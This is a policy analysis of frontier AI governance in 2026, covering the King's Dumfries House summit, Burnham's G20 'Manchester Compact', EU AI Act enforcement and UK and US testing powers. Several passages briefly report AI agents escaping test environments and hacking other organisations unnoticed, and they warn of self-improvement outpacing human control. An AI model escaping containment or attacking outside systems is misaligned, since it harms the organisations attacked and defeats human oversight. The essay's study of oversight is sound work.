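On 17 September 2026, King Charles gathered about 30 executives, officials and researchers at Dumfries House in Scotland. The talks were organised by the Ditchley Foundation, which has run off-the-record discussions for decades. Its usual format has no communiqué, according to The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit*, published before the event. The King asked for "sufficient means of control before it is all too late", according to ABC News' *The king and AI* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, replied that companies should hold back products that are not safe enough and said they had always done so.

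The executives made no public commitments at the gathering, as Stan (2026) reported in *We will not lose control of our destiny*. But the gathering was part of the effort to keep AISI's access to unreleased models, and Narayan said that effort continued at the UN General Assembly in New York. If the gathering helped, it did more for testing than the Paris and New Delhi declarations, even though it was private and there was nothing to sign.

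The same month, Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker for the global agreement he wants from its G20 presidency, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). Several heads of state also issued a joint "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, called for more immediate action in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (2026).

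On 29 November, the AI Security Institute (2026) sent Burnham a four-page letter about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI with no human involvement. The next day he read parts of it to the House of Commons Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of the other committees. The institute wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

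The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quoted another passage, which said there was "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The newspaper also attributed to the letter the statement that self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", but in the transcript Byrne (2026) published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the prime minister says those words himself. The AI Security Institute called the extent of self-improvement highly uncertain, and its *Technical primer*, published with the letter, notes that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

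The UK government had already given a similar warning in 2023, when it wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that the ability to develop powerful systems "outpaces our ability to make them safe". By 2026, after three more summits, the government had far better evidence for much the same worry.

### Four principles and a compact

Burnham gave the committee four principles to start a discussion among G20 countries:

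1. **Control.** AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. **Transparency.** Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. **Independent verification.** Outside experts check whether developers are managing the risks, possibly from inside the laboratories.
4. **AI for good.** Developers maximise the benefits and keep their models away from people who would misuse them.

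Burnham hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where the United States hands over the presidency. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, about two months after he abolished the cabinet committee on digital and technology.

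Independent verification and quick incident reporting go beyond what the companies promised in Seoul. But none of the four principles sets a level of risk at which development must stop, whereas the Seoul pledge at least made each company choose one for itself. They also leave open who would send the experts into a laboratory and what would happen if it refused them. Liam Byrne pressed Burnham on whether the companies would cooperate, pointing out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham answered that people in the leading laboratories had told him intervention was needed. That is encouraging, but companies that ask for guardrails in general may still object to particular ones.

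The diplomacy looks even harder. G20 leaders decide by consensus, so Britain needs all 20 of its fellow members to agree, and the group has no permanent secretariat. According to The Next Web, the United States has been asking the G20 not to build any AI governance machinery. Burnham may have had this in mind when he credited the word "guardrails" to President Trump. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, also lists China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a tight timetable as obstacles.

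Its headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing". Going ahead with only the countries that agree would remove the vetoes, but an agreement without the United States and China would leave out the governments with authority over nearly all the leading developers.

Burnham accepted that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. Yet Britain intends to put international agreement ahead of dedicated AI legislation at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This is the wrong order for anything Parliament could require by itself. A law on reporting incidents in Britain does not need the consent of 20 other members, and passing one would give Burnham something to show them. After the Hugging Face incident, Onwurah asked in a letter on the UK Parliament website whether voluntary commitments from companies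 were still sufficient. The compact would not settle that question unless governments then put it into law.

### Would one international body do better?

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp weighed the case for a central organisation in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), using the history of environmental, trade and security agreements. Their arguments, some for centralisation and some against, have held up well.

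A single international body for AI would have two advantages over scattered forums. It could build up political authority, whereas the summits have no authority of their own to pass from one host to the next. It would also spare governments from sending delegations to many overlapping meetings, which matters most to countries with few diplomats. A small country that wants a say on AI must now follow the summits, the G20, and the UN's scientific panel and dialogue.

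However, central institutions are slow to create and harder to redirect afterwards than a looser system. An agency designed at Bletchley would probably have concentrated on testing models shortly before release, since governments and companies agreed to that there. But by late 2026, some of the most urgent problems, including self-improvement and agents escaping from tests, arose inside companies before any release.

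Cihon and colleagues also describe a trade-off between breadth and depth, because strict rules drive members away and rules that everybody accepts tend to be weak. The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, which required little of them. Paris complicates the pattern, because the United States and the UK rejected a text that was hardly strict. Governments also refuse to sign texts because they dislike the subject or the other signatories.

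Two further arguments about a central body depend on its design. The first is that it could prevent forum shopping, in which governments or companies take an issue to whichever forum suits them. Forum shopping is sometimes useful, though. For example, campaigners for a ban on landmines left a stalled UN process and got a treaty in Ottawa in 1997. It is already common in AI. Burnham has chosen the G20, while Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called in July for a global standards organisation based in the United States. The second argument is that a central body could impose coordination, although separate institutions sometimes coordinate by themselves.

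In 2020 the three expected fragmentation to persist and recommended watching whether the separate institutions were organising themselves or were "simply inadequate". They warned that locking in a badly designed central body could be worse than having none. Six years on, the institutes have organised themselves fairly well to test models and share evidence, but the arrangement is inadequate for holding companies and governments to their promises.

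An IAEA for AI would need agreement from governments that could not settle on risk thresholds, so it is a poor place to start. A small permanent team that records each commitment, checks it every year and publishes the results would need far less agreement. Britain could pay for one during its G20 presidency without other governments' approval, as it paid for the scientific report.

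## Has the European Union solved the problem by assigning responsibility in law?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has largely settled who makes decisions about general-purpose models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can now make a company withdraw a model from the market in all 27 member states. For most other uses of AI, the Act relies on national authorities, which many governments were slow to appoint. Security remains mostly a national matter.

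### Who does what under the AI Act

The Act separates models from the systems that people build with them. GPT-5 is a model, and a tool that uses it to screen job applicants is a system. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through its AI Office, while national authorities supervise most systems. Marcelin (2026) calls this division of supervision a hybrid model in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

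The Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. It bans a few practices, such as harmful manipulation, sets standards for "high-risk" systems, and requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", including cyber attacks and loss of human control.

| Body | What it covers | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
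| AI Office, part of the Commission | General-purpose models, systems whose maker also built the model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines | Demand documents, evaluate models, require changes, impose fines, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| National market surveillance authorities | Most other AI systems | Demand documents, data sets and source code, require corrections, and impose fines |
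| National notifying authorities | The organisations that certify high-risk systems | Approve and monitor those organisations |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | AI used by EU institutions | Monitor the institutions and, under certain conditions, fine them |
| AI Board, with one representative per member state | Consistency across the EU | Advise and coordinate |
| Scientific panel of 60 independent experts | Mainly risks from general-purpose models | Warn the AI Office and help it evaluate models |

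The AI Board is a typical coordinating body. The scientific panel has slightly more influence, because its formal alerts can lead the AI Office to evaluate a model.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) sets out how the office's powers escalate. The office can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself and ask for the source code. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk or, in the extreme case, to recall the model. A company can offer commitments during this process, and the Commission can make them legally binding, as it does in competition cases. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

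The division of responsibility between the AI Office and national authorities can be confusing because it depends partly on whether the same company built the model and the product. Suppose a French company builds a customer service chatbot on OpenAI's model, and the chatbot doesn't tell people that it is a machine. The French authorities are responsible. If OpenAI had built the same chatbot, the AI Office would be responsible, and if the European Parliament were using it on its own website, the European Data Protection Supervisor would be. Unlike in Washington or London, only one authority is responsible in each case, but a customer with a complaint would need to know who built the model and who built the chatbot to identify the right one.

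### The timetable after the omnibus

The EU has already amended the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" on AI, a package of changes meant to simplify the rules. The European Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026, in *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, and it took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The main dates are now these:

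| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models, and the deadline for governments to name their authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's enforcement powers over those developers, and transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content |
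| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

The omnibus delayed the high-risk rules, which were due in August 2026, by 16 months. The Commission had linked the delay to whether technical standards and certification would be ready in time. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the same package's new bans concerning sexual images took effect faster, within five months.

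The omnibus did not delay the powers over general-purpose models. It also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for systems whose maker also built the underlying model, a responsibility that national authorities would otherwise have had. This was a small structural change, and the EU made it in eight months without creating or closing a department. Scharpf's joint-decision trap did not prevent it, because member states adopt such laws by qualified majority, so no single government has a veto.

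### Has the AI Office used its powers?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received one (Global Relay, *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*), and developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. The Commission didn't name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said it had left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026).

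In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to "get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), by October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other organisations, but it is doubtful whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. No fine or recall seems to have followed by early December.

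This is a fairly brisk start. According to Christoph, when the Commission gained similar powers over large online platforms under the Digital Services Act (DSA) in 2023, it opened a case against X within months but fined nobody in the first year.

The AI Office's "first tool of choice" is still technical compliance dialogues, and it may use its formal powers when those are not sufficient, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. These dialogues sound much like the voluntary cooperation that CAISI and AISI rely on, but a company that refuses now risks a fine. Before August, the Commission spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos and obtained agreement only in June, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. With the new powers, it shouldn't have to wait so long for the next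 such model.

The extra year for older models matters less than it might seem because it covers only models on the market before August 2025, and the leading companies have since replaced their best models several times.

### A powerful office with about 40 safety staff

The AI Office now lacks staff more than power. In June 2026 Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. Three days later, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

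If all 38 new staff had joined the safety unit, it would have nearly doubled in size. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times still put the unit at about 40 people in late September. The new staff may work in other parts of the office, may not have started, or may be the same people counted differently.

Whichever it is, the unit is small for its task. Britain's AISI, which cannot require companies to hand over a model, has more than twice as many people. According to Christoph, the research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The omnibus then gave the office more systems to supervise. Legislators could grant the office all its powers in a day, but hiring people who can evaluate a frontier model takes years, and AI companies can usually pay them more.

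### Twenty-seven governments choose their authorities

The Act required each government to name at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority by 2 August 2025. According to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025), only Denmark and Lithuania had done so in law by then. A week before the deadline, 21 of the 27 member states had not sent a bill to parliament.

Progress since then has been slow. The Commission's public list of national contact points had seven entries in September 2025, as Euronews (2025) reported, and eight in March 2026, according to Marcelin. The list understates what governments had done, since in April it still left out Denmark, Finland and Hungary, which had all designated authorities. The Future of Life Institute's tracker gives a better count. In June 2026 it showed that nine governments had named both kinds of authority, 12 had made partial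 progress, and six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had named neither.

Even meeting the deadline didn't guarantee a working system. When the transparency rules began in August 2026, the Danish newspaper B.T. reported that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor and that people had nowhere in the country to complain (*EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler*, 2026). Denmark's 2025 law had named three authorities, so their powers most likely did not yet cover the new rules.

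Governments also chose very different bodies. The June tracker lists 21 governments with a chosen or proposed lead authority, and their choices fall into seven rough groups. Nine chose a communications or network regulator, including Germany and Sweden. Four chose a body for digital government, innovation or infrastructure. France and Latvia chose consumer protection authorities, Hungary and Ireland chose ministers, and Spain and Poland chose new bodies dedicated to AI. Italy chose its cyber security agency and Luxembourg its data protection commission. Ireland planned to replace its minister as lead authority with a National AI Office in August.

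*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) mapped 72 bodies in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It found that 67% of the countries divided enforcement among existing regulators, while about 27% concentrated it in one main body. The real number of bodies is probably higher, because the paper's database includes 41 market surveillance authorities, but France, Ireland and the Netherlands alone have named or proposed 42.

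Some of this division is deliberate. Finland includes its energy authority and its medicines agency because they already know those industries. Having many authorities also did not necessarily slow a government down. Cyprus gave all the work to one commissioner and Ireland divided it among 15 bodies, and both were among the nine governments that had finished by June.

Arguments over who should get the job caused some of the delay. Pinto reports that France took months because officials struggled to divide powers among the candidate authorities. Elsewhere, bills waited in parliament or elections held up the process. Data protection regulators were a particular source of conflict. Their European board had recommended them for much of the work, but five governments left them out of their plans. In Germany, the regulators called their exclusion a "massive weakening of fundamental rights".

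The law settled who is responsible in Brussels, but it left each of the 27 member states to decide who would carry out the national responsibilities. The Future of Life Institute's *The AI Act* counts 88 of them. The consequences have been limited so far because the high-risk rules, which will make up much of the national authorities' work, don't begin until December 2027. But the rules on chatbots and deepfakes already apply, and in June Austria had no designated authority to take complaints.

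National officials told Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge*, that contact points and stronger coordination from Brussels would help, but that the problem had no quick solution. The AI Board can bring the national authorities together to share information, but it cannot make a slow authority act.

### Several laws for one chatbot

The AI Act added to an already large set of digital laws. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under the DSA into X and its AI tool, Grok, after manipulated sexual images, some possibly showing children, appeared on the platform. Since 2 December the AI Act has also banned systems that generate such images, so a similar case could now fall under both laws.

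ChatGPT raises the same difficulty, because the Commission has designated it a very large online search engine under the DSA. Lena-Maria Böswald of interface, a policy research group, thinks the DSA should be the main law for harm from ChatGPT's design and use, such as risks to elections or children. The AI Act is still needed to regulate how OpenAI builds and trains the model, which the DSA doesn't cover. As Uuk summarises her argument, the remaining gap is mostly institutional. She wants the Commission's DSA team and the AI Office to connect their risk assessments and use a shared risk matrix.

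Both teams work for the Commission, so this kind of dispute can persist even within a single institution. It should also be one of the easier ones to fix, since Virkkunen could tell the teams to share their files and no new law would be needed.

Data protection law adds another regulator. If a chatbot leaks users' personal details, the national data protection authority can act even if its government gave it no role under the AI Act.

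### Security stays national

The AI Office can require a developer to make a model less useful for hacking, but it has no authority over the people who defend Europe against hackers. Many of the relevant powers in defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure belong to member states, which have no clear mechanisms for using them together, according to *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, a report by the Centre for Future Generations, RAND Europe and other institutions. If a national intelligence service learned that criminals were using a model to attack hospitals, the AI Office might need that information to justify an order to the developer, but it could not compel the service to share it.

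The EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, supports the Commission and was offered access to Mythos by Anthropic, but it is not an intelligence service. Italy has narrowed the gap between AI regulation and security expertise at home by making its cyber security agency responsible for enforcing much of the AI Act, though that agency may be better suited to handling security threats than complaints about unfair hiring tools.

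The EU's AI Office can take a model off sale but has no intelligence agency to call on. Washington's arrangement is nearly the reverse, since the NSA has classified information and skilled hackers but no power to license a model.

### The proposal for a preparedness report

The Centre for Future Generations thinks Europe also lacks an overall plan. It recommends that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen commission an "AGI Preparedness Report". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. The centre and its co-authors think AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier.

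The proposed report is modelled on the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. Someone of similar standing would lead a team with access to officials and finish the report within months. It would cover how Europe can share in the economic gains without depending on others, how societies can prepare for lost jobs and new security threats, and what international rules Europe should seek. It would also specify which actions need the EU and which need national governments.

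The AI Office's job is to enforce rules on companies, so it does not fill this gap. Nobody has the job of asking what Europe would do if its access to the best American models ended overnight, which is roughly what happened to foreign users of Anthropic's models in June. By the centre's figures, Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with 75% in the United States. Europe's AI strategies are spread across several Commission departments and the member states, with limited coordination.

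A report is another way of bringing people together, and it would have no power over anyone. But the proposal is to present the findings to the European Council, which is the right audience because the national leaders who meet there control most of the security powers that the Commission lacks. It is much less certain that they would agree to use those powers together.

A companion paper, the Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness*, shows how much agreement a full plan might need. It selects 20 policies, from a list of more than 40, that remain sound whether AI progress stalls, continues or speeds up sharply. Some need legislation, some money and some both. According to the paper, neither the Commission nor the member states could carry out all 20 alone.

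It also argues that "partial implementation doesn't deliver partial results", which seems too strong. One of the 20, a unified capital market, is by the paper's own ratings very urgent, politically difficult and hard to carry out. But another, hiring AI specialists into government at close to industry pay, would help the AI Office immediately, even if the other 19 never happened.

### A decision for the commissioners

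EU law now establishes who is told about a general-purpose model on the EU market, who assesses it, who decides what to do, who enforces the decision and who answers for it. It is nearly always the Commission, with Virkkunen answering to the European Parliament. A company can also read in advance what the AI Office may demand and how large a fine could be. Anthropic had no comparable guide when Lutnick imposed export controls.

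But the law does not make the commissioners want to act. They have yet to decide whether to regulate AI more strictly, because doing so would hurt Europe economically and geopolitically if other countries didn't follow, according to the New York Times account in Uuk's newsletter. McNeil notes that large EU fines on American technology companies have already annoyed President Trump. The Commission also wants Europe to catch up in AI, so it has much the same conflict of interest that RUSI's analysts saw in Britain's technology department. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of von der Leyen, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

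The Commission could be firmer with its own member states without upsetting Washington. It can bring infringement proceedings against governments that have failed to name their authorities, and these can end in the EU's Court of Justice. By December 2026, 16 months had passed since the deadline for naming authorities.

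## Who has legal power over an AI developer, and where are the gaps?

The European Commission can order a developer to hand over a general-purpose model for evaluation and, in an extreme case, to withdraw it. Neither the British nor the American government has a comparable power written for frontier AI. Both employ skilled testers, but the developer decides whether those testers see a model and what to do about a bad result. Both governments also have older, more general powers over companies, and in 2026 the American government used some of them forcefully.

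### What a testing institute may do

AISI and CAISI both rely on voluntary agreements, under which developers give them access to models before release. The testers try to get the model to help with, say, a cyber attack or a biological weapon, and send the developer their findings. The developer can then fix the problem, dispute it or release the model anyway. The institute can brief its government, and it can publish its results unless the government objects, as the White House did in June when it told CAISI to stop publishing.

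Working on these terms, AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). But *MPs on AI* (Rowe) reports that in 2024 AISI could not get access to some companies' models, even though those companies had agreed at Bletchley to testing. The Commons science committee wanted the next government to name the companies that had refused.

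The same committee worried about how AISI saw its own role. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, AISI had said that it would not "designate any particular AI system as 'safe'". This is sensible, because testers can find a danger but cannot prove that there are no others. But it means that AISI's test results neither license a system nor ban it.

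CAISI has no regulatory powers either, and the June executive order gave no agency authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

In practice the White House soon had more say than that. Anthropic and OpenAI had each chosen which customers could use their strongest hacking models first. In July the administration began to dictate which companies and agencies got access to the latest models, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). An official told CNBC that the White House does not approve companies' releases. That may be literally true, since a company could ignore the White House without breaking the June order. But the government could respond by restricting the company's exports and no longer buying its products.

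### Seventeen days without assured access

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

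Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI and released it only to a group of American organisations. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* that it was the second time in a month the company had declined to submit a model. OpenAI declined to comment.

AISI regained access after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) said the administration had withdrawn its request, which the Telegraph first reported on 11 October. However, when Narayan described AISI's tests to Parliament the next day, the only new model he named was Google's, and Google was not one of the two companies in Politico's report.

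A statutory right to see models would probably have helped prevent the interruption. The White House made a request, not a legal order, so Anthropic could have replied that British law required it to share the model if it wanted to sell it in Britain. But the Commerce Department had already shown in June that it could use export controls to keep Anthropic's models from foreigners. If it had done so again, Anthropic would have faced two conflicting laws. As an American company with most of its staff and computers in the United States, it would almost certainly have obeyed the American one.

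A British law would work better on companies with more to lose in Britain, such as Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee describes most developers of the most advanced models as beyond Britain's jurisdiction. This is true of their training runs, but Parliament can attach conditions to selling a model in Britain, as the EU has done for its own market. Developers would lose less by being shut out of Britain, though, because its market is smaller.

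### Ten gaps and five approaches

The committee's inquiry began on 13 October with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. The committee then heard from four AI companies, followed by AISI and senior officials. Liam Byrne, the chair, said the officials had admitted that the government "has still not decided how or when it will act", according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

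Five weeks later, the committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The right-hand column below compares them with the written statement Narayan had made to Parliament on 12 October, the government's fullest recent account of its plans.

| Gap | What Britain lacks | What the October statement offers |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | A definition of how much danger is too much | Nothing |
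| Access | A right to see a model that its developer wants to keep back | Talks with companies and the US government |
| Verification | Independent checks on developers' safety claims | A study of how British hardware expertise could help |
| Internal use | Enough control over training, containment and use inside a company | Nothing |
| Evidence before release | A duty to show that a model is safe | Voluntary testing by AISI |
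| Incidents | A duty on developers to report them | Possible reporting of near misses under the cyber bill |
| Power to stop | Authority to restrict or halt deployment | Nothing |
| Irreversible release | Enough safeguards before a developer lets anyone download a model | Nothing |
| Liability | Adequate ways for injured people to get redress | Nothing |
| Whistleblowers | Enough protection for staff who report dangers | Nothing |

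The statement came before the report, so it is not a reply. Governments normally have two months to answer a select committee, which gives ministers until mid-January 2027.

Closing one of these gaps does little unless the others are closed too. A power to halt deployment is not much use without a definition of acceptable risk, because an official who used it would have no standard to cite and the company would have none to meet. Anthropic was in roughly that position when Lutnick imposed export controls on its models. A definition would be equally weak without a right of access, since nobody outside the company could check whether a model met it.

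As long as ministers prefer to regulate AI at the point of use, the gap on internal use is the hardest to close, because a model in training has no users yet.

The committee also set out five approaches and thinks all of them may be necessary. Suppose a criminal downloads a foreign company's model and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers.

- **Targeted laws** could require the developer to produce safety evidence before making the model downloadable.
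- **A statutory duty to prevent harm** would apply even if nobody had foreseen this particular attack. British employers already have a broad duty of this kind towards their workers, under a 1974 law that tells them to do what is "reasonably practicable".
- **A digital rights framework** could give the patients protections and a remedy.
- **Criminal law** would punish the person who misused the model.
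- **An international convention** could reach a developer with no business in Britain.

The duty to prevent harm is the most interesting of these because it suits a technology that changes quickly, since Parliament would not have to guess which dangers the next model will bring. This duty would also be the hardest to apply at first, because courts and regulators know much less about what a careful AI laboratory does than about what a careful factory owner does.

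The committee wants the government to publish a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together. Without one, five approaches could easily end up with five different enforcers.

### What the cyber bill can and cannot do

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now in the House of Lords, is the quickest way for ministers to change the law. In May a minister told MPs that the government had included data centres in the bill because of the cyber risks they face and would keep the matter under review, according to Westminster Brief. In June a peer complained that the government was legislating on cyber security but had "hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). By October, Narayan was considering changes to address both AI-driven cyber attacks and loss of control.

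The bill was designed for organisations that could be attacked. It could require a water company to report that an AI agent had nearly got into its pumping controls, but unless ministers widen it considerably, it would not require the agent's developer to report that the agent had escaped.

The US government has been looking at the same side of the problem. In November the Super Intelligence Force discussed how to get critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). The US law on sharing cybersecurity information was due to expire the following month.

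Reports from victims are useful, but victims don't always notice an incident. In the summer Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases where its models had escaped the test environment. Two affected companies had noticed nothing unusual until Anthropic told them, according to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report. A reporting duty that covered only those two companies would have produced no reports.

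### Should the tester become the regulator?

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes a bill the British government was drafting to deal with risks to the public from frontier AI. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would make AI companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day. The government never introduced the bill.

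There are good practical reasons to give AISI regulatory powers. It already has the specialists, and the European Commission's slow progress in staffing its own safety unit suggests that a new regulator would take a long time to catch up. A separate regulator would also compete with AISI for the same few people. And if AISI could act on the dangers it found, it would not have to wait for another body to review its test results.

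The main objection is that developers may be more open with a tester that cannot punish them. They give AISI unreleased models and discuss the models' weaknesses, but they might hand over only the legal minimum if each answer could lead to a fine. A regulator's decisions must also hold up in court, so its researchers may become reluctant to publish early or uncertain findings. And a body that has cleared a model has a reason to defend that decision when its staff later discover a flaw.

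The objection about openness is weaker after September. The companies' cooperation was valuable, but AISI lost it because of another government's request and could lose it again. The institute's place in government is a better reason for caution. AISI is in the Cabinet Office under a minister who also works in the business department, whereas British regulators usually have some legal independence from ministers.

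British air safety separates investigation from regulation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch can demand evidence by law to find out why an accident happened, but it punishes nobody. The Civil Aviation Authority regulates the airlines. Parliament could similarly give AISI a legal right to examine models and give another body the power to halt a deployment. The comparison is imperfect because air accident investigators mostly arrive after a crash, while AISI would need access before anything went wrong.

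The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee seems to favour some separation. It wants ministers to protect and strengthen AISI's access to models and talent, but would leave decisions about acceptable risk to the government. Its summary does not name a body to enforce those decisions. The Joint Committee on Human Rights called more definitely for a new regulator. Its 20 recommendations also include due diligence duties for developers and the organisations that use their systems, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*.

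Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should depend less on early access to models and should help build a British industry of private firms that check AI systems. AISI could help set the requirements, and the UK Accreditation Service, which vouches for testing laboratories, could certify the firms that met them. They also warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff.

This would give AISI more influence over companies that buy and use AI, and government contracts could create demand for the checks. It would have less effect on developers, because private auditors, like AISI, need access, and a developer can refuse it to either unless a law or an important customer requires it.

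The United States is about to try private auditing without a law. On 3 December the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force and company executives set deadlines for four goals of their voluntary accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). One goal is to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, which is very fast. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, outsiders will want to know what the auditor may examine and whether it may publish a critical report.

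### How Congress divides AI

Only Congress can give a federal agency new legal power over AI developers, and its committees divide responsibility for AI in much the same way as the executive branch does.

| Subject | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI and technical standards | Commerce, Science and Transportation | Science, Space and Technology |
| Consumer protection and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Commerce, Science and Transportation | Energy and Commerce |
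| Export controls | Banking, Housing and Urban Affairs | Foreign Affairs |
| CISA and civilian cyber security | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Homeland Security |
| The NSA and military AI | Armed Services; Intelligence | Armed Services; Intelligence |
| Liability and copyright | Judiciary | Judiciary |

The June order put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of frontier models, so several pairs of committees have a claim to oversee one voluntary framework. The committees that know CAISI best have no special claim to oversee the export controls that took Anthropic's models offline. In the House, the Speaker can send different parts of one bill to several committees, and each may want changes before it releases the bill. A bill that gives all the work to one agency also takes influence from the committees that oversee the others.

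The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would put one official, the energy secretary, in charge of a mandatory testing programme for the most powerful models. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill in September 2025. A developer could not deploy such a model without taking part, and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day for breaking the rules. The secretary would then send Congress a plan for permanent oversight.

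The Energy Department is a plausible choice because its laboratories have some of the world's largest supercomputers and long experience with nuclear secrets. But the bill would change the lead agency again, after the NSA replaced Commerce in June.

Anthropic has circulated a very different draft, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. Under it, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and model evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates complained that the draft was weaker than legislation already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

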